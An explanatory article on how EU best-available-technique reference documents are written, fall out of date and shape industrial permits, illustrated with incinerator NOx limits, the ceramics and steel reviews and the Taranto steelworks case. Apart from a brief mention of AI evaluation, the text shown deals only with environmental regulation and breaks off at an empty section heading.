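# How EU best-available-technique documents fall out of date, what the 2024 Industrial Emissions Directive changed, and whether such a process could keep pace with AI evaluation

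## What BAT reference documents are and how they reach a factory permit

In a best available techniques (BAT) reference document, or BREF, the European Commission records how far large plants in an industrial sector can limit their pollution, and with which techniques. Under the Industrial Emissions Directive (IED), the EU law on permits for large industrial plants, national authorities must use the conclusions of these documents when they decide how much a plant may emit. The law covers more than 52,000 installations, including steelworks, refineries, cement kilns, chemical plants, waste incinerators and large pig and poultry farms, according to *Science at the heart of EU Policy*, a web page of EU-BRITE, the Commission bureau that coordinates the work. The documents were guidance under the 1996 directive that preceded the IED. The IED, adopted in 2010, made their conclusions binding on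 the authorities that issue permits.

Any law that requires the best current practice, in pollution control or elsewhere, must set out who updates that standard and how often. Lawmakers now face this choice for AI evaluation, the testing of AI models for dangerous capabilities or harmful tendencies.

### What "best available techniques" means

Article 3 of the IED, in the consolidated text of the European Union's *Directive 2010/75/EU* (2024), defines each of the three words separately.

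"Techniques" covers both the technology in a plant and how a company designs, builds, maintains, operates and decommissions the plant. Running a furnace well can therefore count as BAT, just as installing a filter can. The first item on the BAT list for waste incinerators, for instance, is an environmental management system, which is a set of procedures and responsibilities, not equipment.

A technique is "available" once it has been developed to a scale at which the sector can use it under economically and technically viable conditions, taking into account its costs and advantages. The company running the plant (the operator) must also have reasonable access to it. The technique doesn't have to be made or used in the EU already, so a method that works at full scale only in Asian plants could qualify. A method that has worked only in a pilot plant could not qualify, however clean it is. The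 directive calls a novel method of this kind an "emerging technique" if, once commercially developed, it could protect health and the environment better than existing BAT, or equally well with greater cost savings.

"Best" means most effective in achieving a high general level of protection for the environment as a whole. The 2024 revision of the IED added human health and the climate to this definition. The words "as a whole" matter because a technique that cuts one pollutant can raise another. Incinerators, for example, often remove nitrogen oxides by adding ammonia to the flue gas, and some of the ammonia leaves through the stack. The experts who write the documents have to weigh both effects.

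In the definition, "best" means a standard close to that of the cleanest plants in operation, but "available" limits it to what a whole sector can install and pay for. Much of the argument over any given document is about where to set the standard between the two.

### From evidence to a binding decision

A BREF is primarily a record of evidence. It describes the processes and techniques used in a sector, their emissions and consumption, the techniques that experts considered as candidates for BAT, and emerging techniques. EU-BRITE's *FAQs* explain that a BREF may describe a "Low-NOx Burner" but names no brands. Each document has between 300 and 1,300 pages, according to the Joint Research Centre (2022), the Commission's in-house science service. By June 2024 the Commission had issued 34. EU-BRITE's *BAT reference documents* shows that most cover one sector, such as glass or textiles, while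 a few "horizontal" ones cover matters common to many sectors, such as energy efficiency and industrial cooling.

The BAT conclusions are the only binding part of a BREF. They set out which techniques count as BAT, where plants can apply them, how operators should monitor the results and, for many pollutants, what emissions to expect. The Commission adopts the conclusions as a separate decision and publishes them in the EU's Official Journal in every official language. From then on, they are the reference for permit conditions across the EU.

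The emission figures in the conclusions are called BAT-associated emission levels, or BAT-AELs. A BAT-AEL is the range of emissions that plants achieve using one BAT or a combination in normal operation, which excludes start-ups, shutdowns and breakdowns. The range is always expressed as an average over a stated period, such as a day, under stated measuring conditions.

In the last step, the competent authority, the public body that issues a plant's permit, uses the conclusions to write an emission limit value into the permit. This is a ceiling that the plant may not exceed over a given period. A BAT-AEL is usually a range and describes what a class of plants can achieve, whereas an emission limit value is a single number that legally binds one operator. The authority must keep the plant's emissions in normal operation within the BAT-AEL, and since the 2024 revision it must also set the strictest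 limit that the plant can achieve. It may go above the range only where the plant's location, local environment or technical characteristics would make the costs disproportionate to the environmental benefit.

Authorities may not, however, prescribe a technology. They must base the limit on BAT, but the operator can meet it by any method that works, including techniques that appear after a document is published. This flexibility allows operators to adopt newer techniques but does not require them to.

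Some BREFs date from before the IED and have never been fully revised. Article 13 of the directive lets their conclusions serve as BAT conclusions for most purposes, but exempts them from the rule that ties emission limits to BAT-AELs. Regulators in those sectors therefore use the old document when writing permits, but it does not determine the emission limits they set.

### Who writes the documents and who votes

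The European Bureau for Research on Industrial Transformation and Emissions, or EU-BRITE, organises the work from Seville as part of the Joint Research Centre. The Commission founded it in 1997 as the European IPPC Bureau (for integrated pollution prevention and control) and renamed it in 2024. People in the field still call this work the "Sevilla process".

The bureau convenes a technical working group for each document, usually with more than 100 experts from member states, industry, environmental organisations and the Commission, who exchange data and argue over what counts as BAT. According to the Joint Research Centre, the bureau had only 16 scientific staff plus support in 2022 and worked with over 1,900 outside experts. *INCITE* (Aries, 2024), a presentation by a project leader at the bureau, puts the number of experts above 2,100.

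Once the working group has finished, a standing Forum of member states, industry and environmental organisations gives the Commission an opinion on the proposed content. The Commission must publish this opinion and take it into account. A committee of member state representatives then votes on the BAT conclusions, and the Commission adopts them. Industry and environmental organisations take part in both the working group and the Forum but have no vote on the conclusions.

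### One pollutant from published range to permit

Nitrogen oxides (NOx) from waste incinerators show how a published range becomes a limit. These gases form when something burns in air at high temperature, and they harm lungs and vegetation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/2010* (2019) contains the BAT conclusions for waste incineration, including the NOx range. The Forum gave its opinion on 27 February 2019, the Commission adopted the decision on 12 November, and the Official Journal published it on 3 December.

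The decision lists several techniques against NOx, two of which matter most here. In selective non-catalytic reduction, the operator injects ammonia or a similar reagent into the hot gas, where it turns NOx into nitrogen and water. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) uses the same chemistry with a catalyst and can reach lower levels, but the equipment takes up room that an existing plant may not have. The BAT-AELs reflect this. In milligrams per cubic metre of flue gas, as a daily average, they are:

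| Type of plant | NOx range |
|---|---|
| New plant | 50–120 |
| Existing plant | 50–150 |
| Existing plant where SCR is not applicable | 50–180 |

Recital 29 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1785* (2024), which amended the IED, gives the reasons for using ranges. The same technique performs differently at different installations, some techniques do not suit some installations, and a combination of techniques may work better for certain pollutants. For incinerators, the waste also matters, because a plant that burns nitrogen-rich material may be unable to reach 50.

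These figures mean little without their measuring conditions. An operator could lower the concentration of any pollutant simply by blowing more air into the flue gas, so the decision converts every reading to dry gas at a standard temperature and pressure with 11% oxygen. Since air is about 21% oxygen, the conversion for oxygen is:

corrected concentration = measured concentration × (21 − 11) / (21 − measured oxygen)

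If a plant measures 120 milligrams in gas that contains 13% oxygen, the corrected figure is 120 × 10/8, or 150. That is the top of the ordinary range for existing plants, though the uncorrected reading appeared comfortably below it.

The EEB, a network of European environmental organisations, criticised the upper levels of 150 and 180 in its *Waste Incineration BATC 2019 briefing* (2019). It said they were higher than those in the previous document, from 2006, and contradicted the data that plants had supplied for the review. The EEB campaigns for tighter limits, so its reading of the data is partisan. But its complaint shows that the upper end of a BAT-AEL is a judgement about how weak a performance can still count as BAT, which measurements alone cannot settle.

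The incinerator on Dublin's Poolbeg peninsula was an existing plant when the decision came out. Its operator, Dublin Waste to Energy, had applied in June 2019 to burn 690,000 tonnes of waste a year instead of 600,000, and Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency used the licence review to bring the licence into line with the new conclusions. The agency's inspector compared the old limits, the proposed limits and the BAT-AELs in *Inspector's Report on an Industrial Emissions Licence Review* (Cope, 2023), which recommended lowering the daily average limit for NOx from 200 milligrams to 180.

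That figure falls within the published range only under the exception for plants where SCR is not applicable, and it is the highest value the exception permits. The recommended daily limits for dust, sulphur dioxide, hydrogen chloride and ammonia were also at the upper end of their ranges. The law allowed this in 2023, before the duty to set the strictest achievable limit existed. The new conclusions lowered the NOx ceiling by a tenth, but a plant could in principle have faced a limit anywhere from 50 to 180 under the same document.

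The Environmental Protection Agency granted the new licence on 16 October 2023. The *Industrial Emissions Licence* (2023) names the 2019 decision as its reference for BAT and sets out how to judge compliance. Before calculating an average, the operator subtracts an allowance for measurement error, which can be up to 20% of the limit for nitrogen dioxide. With a limit of 180, a raw reading of up to 216 could still comply. The number in a permit thus depends on the rule for calculating compliance as well as on the BAT-AEL. These rules differ between countries, which is one reason the 2024 revision required the Commission to set a common method.

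### Four years for existing plants, none for new ones

When new BAT conclusions are published for an existing plant's main activity, Article 21 of the European Union directive gives the authority four years to reconsider all the permit's conditions, update them where necessary, and make sure the plant complies. The review must also cover any other applicable conclusions published since the last one, so an operator with several activities does not need a separate review for each.

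A new plant gets no such period, so its first permit must follow the conclusions. The incineration decision defines a new plant as one that receives its first permit after publication, or one that completely replaces an older plant. The table gives new plants a separate, tighter NOx range because a company that has yet to build can leave room for a catalyst.

For incinerators, the four years ended on 3 December 2023. Dublin's licence came about seven weeks earlier, and some of the stricter limits that Cope recommended, including those for mercury, other heavy metals and dioxins, were to replace the old ones only on 12 November 2023. An existing plant could therefore run lawfully for almost all of the four years on limits that the Commission had already replaced. The four years also start only at publication, so they add to the time that the working group, the Forum and the committee take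 to produce the document.

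## How a review runs and how old the documents become

New BAT conclusions typically appear in the Official Journal about six years after the review began, when the emission data behind them are about four years old. Under recital 13 of the 2010 directive, the Commission should aim to update each BREF within eight years of the previous version. A recital explains a law's purpose and is not binding by itself. The Commission has missed this aim for most BREFs, so in most sectors the conclusions stay in force longer than EU legislators intended.

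### The timetable of 2012

The guidance for running a review is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 10 February 2012* (2012), usually known by its number, 2012/119/EU. An ordinary review with one formal draft should take 24 to 29 months:

| Step | Planned months | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Call to the working group and collection of wishes | 2 | 2 |
| Preparation and kick-off meeting | 3 | 5 |
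| Plant data and other information | 6 | 11 |
| First formal draft | 4–6 | 15–17 |
| Comments on the draft | 2–3 | 17–20 |
| Final meeting | 3–5 | 20–25 |
| Final draft | 4 | 24–29 |
| Forum opinion, committee vote, publication | no period set | – |

A second draft raises the total to between 29 and 39 months. The Commission expected to need a second draft mainly for new documents and for reviews that greatly extend the scope of an existing document.

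A review starts when the bureau in Seville reactivates the working group. Members of the Forum nominate experts, who send in their "wishes", now called initial positions. A wish might concern a missing emission level, an obsolete technique or a new technique to add, and should come with reasons and any available evidence. The bureau sorts the wishes and prepares the kick-off meeting, where the group settles the scope of the review, the data it needs and who will supply them. These choices are hard to undo, because if the group leaves a pollutant out of the questionnaire, two years later it will probably lack the data to set an emission level for that pollutant.

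Operators of selected plants then fill in questionnaires on their emissions, their consumption of energy, water and materials, and the techniques they use. Members of the working group check the answers before passing them on, and bureau staff can visit plants. The guidance also calls for a clear cut-off date, after which the bureau accepts new information only in exceptional circumstances and uses it only if it contributes substantially to the conclusions. Results from a plant that starts up too late to meet the cut-off will therefore normally have to wait for the next review.

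The bureau uses the questionnaires to rank the plants by their emissions of each pollutant and to note which techniques each one uses. The working group then chooses a range. *Support to the evaluation of the Industrial Emissions Directive* (Grebot, Tweed and colleagues, 2020), a consultants' study for the Commission, gives the example of suspended solids in waste water from chemical plants, for which the group chose a BAT-AEL of 5 to 35 milligrams per litre. That range included about 52 of some 72 data points. A BAT-AEL therefore largely describes what the sampled plants achieved in the years they reported on, and it stays the same when those plants improve.

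The bureau writes a first draft, and members have two months to comment on it, or three if the period includes the summer or year-end holidays. At the final meeting the group goes through the draft conclusions and seeks consensus, though the European Commission's guidance does not require the group to reach it. Members who still disagree can have a "split view" recorded in the document, but only if they base it on information that was already available. After the meeting the bureau prepares the final draft.

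The Forum must receive the final draft at least eight weeks before it meets, but the guidance sets no period for the Forum's opinion, the committee vote or publication.

### What completed reviews took

The most detailed public record of how long reviews have taken is the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency's *Tabell över vad som hände/händer när i arbetet med BREF- och BAT-slutsatsdokumenten* (2025), which lists the month of each step in each review. The nine completed reviews it covers took between 62 and 84 months, with a median of 72, from reactivation of the working group to publication in the Official Journal.

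The next table breaks down six of them, in months. The first three ended before the Covid-19 pandemic and the others ran through it.

| Review (year published) | Reactivation to kick-off | Kick-off to last questionnaires | Questionnaires to first draft | First draft to final meeting | Final meeting to publication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Plan* | *5* | *6* | *4–6* | *5–8* | *4, to final draft only* | *24–29, to final draft only* |
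| Waste treatment (2018) | 5 | 11 | 14 | 15 | 17 | 62 |
| Waste incineration (2019) | 8 | 15 | 13 | 11 | 20 | 67 |
| Food, drink and milk (2019) | 10 | 11 | 16 | 16 | 19 | 72 |
| Textiles (2022) | 10 | 10 | 8 | 18 | 18 | 64 |
| Ferrous metals processing (2022) | 12 | 16 | 12 | 23 | 21 | 84 |
| Slaughterhouses (2023) | 11 | 12 | 12 | 18 | 12 | 65 |

Every step in every review took longer than planned, except that the waste treatment review reached its kick-off meeting on schedule. According to the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency, the pandemic delayed most of the reviews then under way, to varying degrees. But it cannot be the main cause of the overrun, because the three earlier reviews also took more than five years.

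After the final meeting, five to eleven months passed before the Forum met, another four to seven before the committee voted, and three to six more before publication. The Forum can clarify wording or correct the record of a disagreement, but nobody collects new plant data during this period, so the evidence is a year or more older by the time the document is published.

Grebot and colleagues report shorter durations, from just over three years for wood-based panels to more than five for large combustion plants. Their figures appear to cover the drafting of the document but not its adoption.

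### Why reviews take so long

The consultants' and the Commission's findings suggest that the 2012 timetable allowed too little time for the work and that the bureau could not run enough reviews at once. Neither measured how much each cause contributes to the delay.

Working groups range from about 60 people to more than 250. The group for large combustion plants, whose review was the most extensive at the time, had 289 members, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of Directive 2010/75/EU and final reports on its predecessor legislation* (2017). They collected 580 plant questionnaires, made 24 site visits and considered 225 reports and case studies. The first draft drew 8,510 comments. The conclusions contained 267 BAT-AELs for emissions to air alone, whereas those for wood-based panels contained 16. This difference in number probably explains much of the difference in drafting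 time.

Participants told the consultants that the data-collection questionnaires were complex and burdensome, and that member states selected their example plants inconsistently. Operators often did not supply cost data, partly for confidentiality reasons. When information is incomplete, the bureau has to ask for the rest or look for it elsewhere.

Some of the added time came from attempts to improve the process. After a workshop in Berlin in 2014, the bureau and the working groups held more webinars and more intermediate meetings on questionnaires and data. The Swedish table shows a workshop on data quality before the first draft in every review from ferrous metals onwards, and most reviews also had one on data analysis before the final meeting. The 2012 timetable includes neither workshop. These workshops may well prevent later disputes, but the reviews that used them have not been faster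 overall.

The bureau's capacity is the tightest constraint. The bureau and the working groups had the resources to handle six to eight documents at a time, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of the Industrial Emissions Directive (IED)* (2020). There are now 22 sets of BAT conclusions, so updating each one every eight years, as intended, would allow an average of only about 2.2 to 2.9 years per review at that capacity.

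The planned 24 to 29 months would fit within that limit. But the six reviews in the table took 3.8 to 5.3 years just to reach the final meeting. At that speed, the bureau would need to run about 10 to 14 reviews at a time. That estimate excludes the older documents that have no conclusions under the IED and the new ones for sectors such as mining and battery factories.

Cost is a weak reason for holding so few reviews. Grebot and colleagues estimated that a review costs its participants a total of between €3.6 million and €20.7 million, with an average of €7.9 million. The Commission's evaluation put the benefits of the steel conclusions at €932 million a year, against investment costs of €90 million a year. The benefit estimate is uncertain, partly because most of the steel industry chose not to cooperate with the assessment, but it would have to be many times too high to change the comparison.

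Most respondents to the consultants' survey found the length of the process about right. Industry was more likely than other groups to call it too short, while national authorities and environmental groups were more likely to call it too long. Industry and national authorities differed more sharply on whether the process was flexible and fast enough to deal with new environmental issues: 66% of industry respondents agreed that it was, but only 10% of national authorities did. Companies have an interest in postponing stricter limits, but they may also want more time because they supply most of the plant data.

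### Ceramics: nineteen years with the same document

In August 2007, the Commission adopted the BREF for ceramics, which covers bricks, tiles, tableware, sanitaryware and similar products. Under the eight-year aim, a new version would have been due in August 2015. The bureau did not reactivate the working group until June 2019.

The kick-off meeting followed 18 to 20 months later, instead of the planned five. The bureau held it online in several sessions between December 2020 and February 2021. A log kept by ASCER, the Spanish tile makers' association, records eight-hour sessions of the working group on 18 and 23 February, and five-hour meetings of Cerame-Unie, the European industry association, after each one to prepare comments. A subgroup began work on the questionnaire in April 2021, and operators filled it in between January and June 2022.

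The longest delay came next. The bureau circulated a first draft in August 2023, but it lacked the chapter on BAT conclusions, probably because EU legislators were revising the IED at the time. In July 2024 the working group received an informal paper on how to word conclusions under the revised law. The complete draft, "Updated Draft 1" (European Commission, 2025), is dated November 2024, 29 months after the last questionnaires, whereas the plan allows four to six months for this step. EU-BRITE (2025) announced the draft in January 2025 and asked for comments by 28 February.

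*Navigating the Ceramics Best Available Technique Reference Document Revision*, an article in the trade magazine zi-online, gave December 2025 as the latest expected date for the final meeting and the first half of 2026 for publication. It also listed points the industry disputed, including where to draw the line between best available and emerging techniques, especially for electric kilns and other electrification. The meeting took place from 2 to 6 February 2026 with more than 130 experts, according to EU-BRITE's *BREF News* (2026).

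The bureau then moved faster than planned. *Ceramic Manufacturing Industry*, EU-BRITE's web page for the review, lists a final draft dated April 2026, two months after the meeting and 82 months after reactivation. The Forum opinion, the vote and publication were still to come. In September 2026 the bureau's list still showed no adopted conclusions for ceramics.

By December 2026 the 2007 document was more than 19 years old, and the questionnaire data for its replacement were four and a half years old. With the four-year compliance period added, some kilns could run on permits based on the 2007 document until after 2030.

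### The age of the documents today

Ceramics is an extreme case, but most of the other documents are also past the eight-year mark. The list that EU-BRITE keeps on its website, as it stood in September 2026, gives these dates for the 22 sets of BAT conclusions adopted under the IED:

| Date on the list | Sector | Age in December 2026 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Glass | 14.8 |
| March 2012 | Iron and steel | 14.8 |
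| February 2013 | Tanning of hides and skins | 13.8 |
| April 2013 | Cement, lime and magnesium oxide | 13.7 |
| December 2013 | Chlor-alkali | 13.0 |
| September 2014 | Pulp, paper and board | 12.3 |
| October 2014 | Refining of mineral oil and gas | 12.2 |
| November 2015 | Wood-based panels | 11.1 |
| June 2016 | Waste water and waste gas in the chemical sector | 10.5 |
| June 2016 | Non-ferrous metals | 10.5 |
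| February 2017 | Intensive rearing of poultry or pigs | 9.8 |
| December 2017 | Large-volume organic chemicals | 9.0 |
| August 2018 | Waste treatment | 8.3 |
| December 2019 | Food, drink and milk | 7.0 |
| December 2019 | Waste incineration | 7.0 |
| June 2020 | Surface treatment with solvents, wood preservation | 6.5 |
| December 2021 | Large combustion plants | 5.0 |
| November 2022 | Ferrous metals processing | 4.1 |
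| December 2022 | Textiles | 4.0 |
| December 2022 | Waste gas in the chemical sector | 4.0 |
| December 2023 | Slaughterhouses and animal by-products | 3.0 |
| November 2024 | Smitheries and foundries | 2.1 |

Thirteen of the 22 are more than eight years old, and the median age is 9.4 years. The list marked none of the thirteen as under review, although the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency expected the steel working group to resume in 2026.

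The list's date for the large combustion plant conclusions is too late. Grebot and colleagues, writing in March 2020, already dated them July 2017. Counted from then, they are also more than nine years old, which brings the total of that age to fourteen. For a few other sectors, the list seems to give the month of adoption instead of publication, but this does not affect the count. The solvent conclusions, for example, are dated June 2020 but were published in the Official Journal in December.

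Ten further BREFs date from before the IED and have no conclusions adopted under it:

| Date | BREF | Age in December 2026 (years) | Status on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2001 | Industrial cooling systems | 25.0 | No review |
| July 2006 | Emissions from storage | 20.4 | No review |
| August 2006 | Organic fine chemicals | 20.3 | No review |
| August 2006 | Surface treatment of metals and plastics | 20.3 | Under review |
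| August 2007 | Ceramics | 19.3 | Under review |
| August 2007 | Ammonia, acids and fertilisers | 19.3 | New document in preparation |
| August 2007 | Other large-volume inorganic chemicals | 19.3 | New document in preparation |
| August 2007 | Polymers | 19.3 | No review |
| August 2007 | Speciality inorganic chemicals | 19.3 | No review |
| February 2009 | Energy efficiency | 17.8 | No review |

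The review for surface treatment of metals and plastics is the closest to completion after ceramics. In July 2026 EU-BRITE scheduled the review's final meeting for the week of 28 September. The bureau is also preparing a new document that covers the whole field of large-volume inorganic chemicals, which currently has two.

The limits that apply to chemical plants are somewhat less out of date than the age of the other chemical documents suggests. In 2019 the Commission did not intend to review these documents individually, and the conclusions on waste water and waste gas apply across the chemical sector. A polymer plant may therefore have fairly recent limits for some pollutants even though its own BREF dates from 2007.

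### How old the evidence behind a permit can get

The age of a document is only part of the delay, because its data were already old at publication and existing plants then have time to comply. Three quantities are enough to work out the total:

- D is the age of the data when the conclusions are published.
- C is the number of years until new conclusions replace them.
- P is the number of years that existing plants have to comply.

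If authorities use the whole compliance period, the evidence behind a plant's limits is D + P years old when the limits take effect. The limits then apply until the plant has to comply with the next conclusions C years later, by which time the evidence is D + P + C years old.

The same sum gives the revision lag, the time between a technique becoming available and permits requiring the performance it makes possible. The lag is D + P if the technique becomes available just in time for the questionnaires, and D + C + P if it just misses them and has to wait for the next review.

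Suppose the data are three years old at publication, the Commission keeps to the eight-year aim and plants have four years to comply. The evidence behind an existing plant's permit is then between 7 and 15 years old. Three years is optimistic, because in the nine reviews recorded by the Swedish agency, 3.5 to 4.7 years passed between the last questionnaires and publication, with a median of 4. With the median, the range becomes 8 to 16 years.

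Even this is an underestimate. The emissions readings are older than the questionnaires in which operators report them, and a technique must have run at full scale somewhere before an operator can report on it.

For a new plant, P is zero. If D is 4 and C is 8, the evidence behind its first permit is between 4 and 12 years old. The plant counts as an existing one when the next conclusions come out.

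The real intervals are much longer than eight years. If the steel working group resumed in 2026 and took the median six years, new conclusions would come out in 2032, 20 years after the last ones. The deadlines added in 2024 may shorten this, but on past performance the calculation looks like this:

| Case | D | C | P | Age of evidence (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-year aim, optimistic data age | 3 | 8 | 4 | 7–15 |
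| Eight-year aim, median data age | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8–16 |
| Iron and steel, new conclusions in 2032 | 4 | 20 | 4 | 8–28 |

The Swedish table does not cover the steel review that ended in 2012, so a D of 4 is an assumption for steel. But the European Commission's evaluation found that most of the work on the steel conclusions took place before the IED was adopted in November 2010, so most of the evidence was at least 16 months old at publication and is now at least 16 years old. Even with a D of only 16 months, the upper figure for steel would be about 25 years. The glass conclusions came out in the same month as the steel conclusions, and the bureau's list showed no review of them under way, so their evidence is likely to become at least as old.

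Faster reviews alone would make a modest difference. If the bureau kept to the 2012 timetable and adoption came a year after the final meeting, as it did for slaughterhouses, D would fall to about two years. The upper figure for steel would then drop from 28 years to 26, whereas an update every eight years would bring it to 16. But the bureau can hardly review documents more often while each review takes four or five years to reach its final meeting, unless it gets the staff to run many more at once.

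## What an outdated document does to permits, and who can act before the next review

BAT conclusions have no expiry date. Article 14(3) of the consolidated IED makes them "the reference for setting the permit conditions" until the Commission replaces them. A steelworks permit can therefore still follow a range set in 2012, even if most of the sector has done better for years.

An old document also doesn't prompt the authority to review the permit. The four-year period for existing plants starts only when the Commission publishes new conclusions. Until then, Article 21(5) obliges the authority to reopen a permit in only a few cases, and the appearance of a better technique is not among them. The main cases are pollution so significant that the limits need revising, safe operation that requires other techniques, and an environmental quality standard that makes reopening necessary. Such a standard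 is a legal requirement for the air, water or soil in a place, such as a maximum concentration of fine dust in outdoor air.

If no BAT conclusions cover a plant, Article 21(4) requires the authority to reconsider its permit where "developments in the best available techniques allow for the significant reduction of emissions". Technical progress alone does not reopen the permit of a plant that has BAT conclusions, even if they are 14 years old.

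Plants covered by a BREF that predates the IED may have neither safeguard. Article 13(7) makes the old conclusions count as BAT conclusions for this purpose, so on a literal reading Article 21(4) does not apply. The four-year period has not started either, because the Commission has never adopted a decision for these sectors. A brickworks with a permit based on the 2007 ceramics document would be in this position.

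### What the steel document leaves out

The Commission adopted the existing steel conclusions in 2012 and issued the full BREF in 2013. EU-BRITE set up the working group for a new steel BREF on 6 March 2026. EU-BRITE's *Iron and Steel survey* (2026) asked the group's members for information by 10 July, and its questions show what the existing document lacks.

The biggest gap in the 2013 document is direct reduction, in which gas turns iron ore into solid iron without a blast furnace. The bureau proposes new sections on it. The document also omits induction furnaces, which some EU steelmakers use, and has little on cleaning the waste gases from secondary metallurgy, the refining of liquid steel. It does not call for continuous monitoring of dust from electric arc furnaces, which some plants may now do. Its chapter on emerging techniques has 22 entries, and the bureau is asking members which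 have become obsolete, which are still emerging and which could now count as BAT.

In its survey answers, the EEB cites an estimate from INCITE, the Commission's innovation centre, that eight plants will add about 17 million tonnes a year of direct reduction capacity between 2026 and 2030. The bureau's files label the steel review "2026-2030", so authorities will have to write permits for at least some of these plants before the new conclusions exist.

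It is harder to establish whether existing steelworks now outperform the 2012 ranges. The EEB told EU-BRITE that average dust emissions in 2022 at the steelworks in Taranto, southern Italy, were well below BAT levels at several points, including coke pushing, sinter crushing and the preparation of blast furnace feed. Most of these points had fabric filters. But the EEB gave no concentrations, and a yearly average hides bad days, so comparing it with a range that applies to shorter periods makes the plant look better than it should. Fabric filters are also long established, so if the comparison holds, it suggests that plants have made better use of a known technique, not that a new one has outperformed the range.

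A sector-wide comparison must wait for the review's questionnaires, which the bureau proposes should cover emissions from 2024 to 2026. The EEB wants the sample to include plants that meet China's ultra-low emission standard, and the definition of BAT allows this.

### Powers and duties between reviews

Authorities do not have to wait for Seville. The IED contains several means of acting earlier, some of them duties and others options:

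| Article | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4) | The authority "may set stricter permit conditions" than the BAT in the conclusions can achieve | Option |
| 14(5) | The authority can base conditions on a BAT "not described in any of the relevant BAT conclusions" | Option, subject to criteria |
| 14(6) | The authority "shall" determine BAT itself where the conclusions do not cover a process or all its environmental effects | Duty |
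| 17(3) | Member states "shall ensure that general binding rules are updated" to reflect developments in BAT | Duty |
| 18 | "Additional measures shall be included in the permit" where an environmental quality standard requires more than BAT can achieve | Duty |
| 19 | Member states must ensure that the authority "follows or is informed of developments in best available techniques" | Duty |

Article 14(4) gives the authority its broadest power to set stricter limits. The authority can use it without a new technique or a breach of a quality standard, though member states may set rules for how it does so. Recital 10 of the directive adds that member states can keep or introduce stricter national protection if it is compatible with the EU treaties and they notify the Commission. But the authority is not required to use its Article 14(4) power, and it may have reason to hesitate, since a stricter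 limit puts a local plant at a disadvantage against competitors elsewhere in the EU. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) lists preserving a level playing field among the IED's aims.

Article 19 requires the authority to keep up with developments and share the information with the public concerned, but the authority can then leave the permit unchanged. Article 17(3) places a stronger duty on countries that use general binding rules, which are national limits that cover a whole category of plants and that individual permits can refer to. These countries must update the rules as BAT develops, although the article sets no deadline.

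Article 14(6) matters most for processes that the old documents omit. Under it, the authority consults the operator and then determines BAT using the criteria in Annex III. A plant can operate under close supervision without its own section in a BREF. For example, ArcelorMittal runs a gas-based direct reduction plant in Hamburg with a permit and continuous monitoring, according to the EEB's answers to EU-BRITE. In 2025 inspectors found that the plant exceeded noise limits and did not meet current standards of noise reduction technology.

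The drawback is that each authority has to do work that the Seville process would otherwise do once for everyone. Flanders has its own BAT centre, which has studied techniques against PFAS, a group of very persistent fluorinated chemicals, across several sectors. The European Environmental Bureau's *Proposals for an EU BREF Process fit for the 2050 goals* (2024) argues that if one member state shows that a substance matters in a sector, the BAT conclusions should cover it by default. Authorities without a research centre would then benefit from the work of those that have one, but only after a review.

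Article 18 can require an authority to go beyond BAT because of local pollution, but it does not require this for a plant with outdated equipment where the air is clean. *Arrêt de la Cour (grande chambre)* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment on the Taranto steelworks, held that EU limits for fine dust in outdoor air are quality standards for this purpose. When reviewing a permit, the authority must consider the combined effect of all sources of a pollutant, and it must set stricter limits for the plant if the air cannot meet the standard without them.

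The judges also ruled that an authority reviewing a permit must consider all emissions from the plant that are scientifically recognised as harmful, including those that nobody assessed for the first permit. The permit can omit limits only for substances with a negligible effect on health and the environment.

Evidence of how authorities use these powers comes mainly from individual cases, such as the new permit for Taranto. According to the EEB's answers to EU-BRITE, the permit sets stricter limits than BAT levels for some water pollutants, such as iron and lead from the blast furnaces, and adds substances including arsenic, cadmium and mercury. The permit followed more than a decade of litigation, so it is weak evidence of what authorities do routinely.

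In a Dutch case that the EEB also cites, the authority responsible for Tata Steel's works in IJmuiden was enforcing existing limits rather than tightening them early. It began proceedings to revoke the permits of two coke plants because their emissions of very hazardous substances exceeded those limits.

### Taranto: more than a decade of postponed deadlines

The Taranto steelworks, long known as Ilva after its owner, covers about 1,500 hectares and employed around 11,000 people in 2019. Existing plants had to comply with the IED's predecessor by 30 October 2007, but Ilva received its first environmental permit only on 4 August 2011. The best-available-technique conclusions for steel followed in 2012. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, permits had to be adapted to them by 28 February 2016.

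In July 2012 a court in Taranto ordered the seizure of the plant's "hot area", which contains the coke ovens and furnaces. The Italian government responded with a decree that declared the works strategically important and let production continue for 36 months, provided Ilva carried out the measures in its permit. Kokott (2023) traces the deadlines in *Ilva and Others*, her opinion as advocate general (an independent adviser to the EU court). A law of 2013 set 3 August 2016 for completing the measures. A decree of January 2015 then treated the clean-up plan as implemented if Ilva had met at least 80% of the requirements due by 31 July that year. The final deadline moved to 30 June 2017, then to 30 September 2017, and for specific clean-up measures to 23 August 2023. If the operator missed this last date for reasons beyond its control, a procedure for another postponement would begin.

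Some of the roughly 300,000 residents of Taranto and the neighbouring towns brought a collective action in Milan, asking for the plant's hot area to close. The Milan court referred questions about the IED to the EU Court of Justice. Italy argued that full compliance with the 2011 permit would have stopped production for several years in a region that depends on the plant for jobs. The Court of Justice replied that EU legislators had already given existing plants time to adapt.

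In June 2024 the judges ruled that the IED bars national rules that repeatedly extend a compliance period where serious and significant risks to health and the environment have been identified. In such cases, the authorities must suspend the plant's operation. The judges left the Milan court to decide whether Italy's extensions were excessive.

The operator, Acciaierie d'Italia, replied in *EU Court ruling on facts no longer relevant* (2024) that the ruling concerned facts from 2013, which large investments, such as covering the plant's raw material yards, had since mostly resolved. But the last deadline fell in 2023. The environment ministry had also opened a permit review in 2019 because of reports of an unacceptable health risk, and that review was still unfinished when the Milan court referred the case in 2022.

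At Taranto, the last measures were due more than eleven years after the steel conclusions were published, instead of within four years. The comparison is rough because those measures came from Ilva's own permits and did not simply repeat the 2012 conclusions. Still, a faster review in Seville would not have shortened this delay.

The 2024 revision strengthened the rules on breaches only in part. Authorities must still suspend a plant whose breach of its permit poses an immediate danger to health. Under a new provision, they "may" also suspend a plant whose persistent breaches endanger health or significantly harm the environment, if the operator has not carried out the remedies in an inspection report. Member states had until 1 July 2026 to put the revision into national law, according to ClientEarth (2025), an environmental law organisation.

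### Stability against speed

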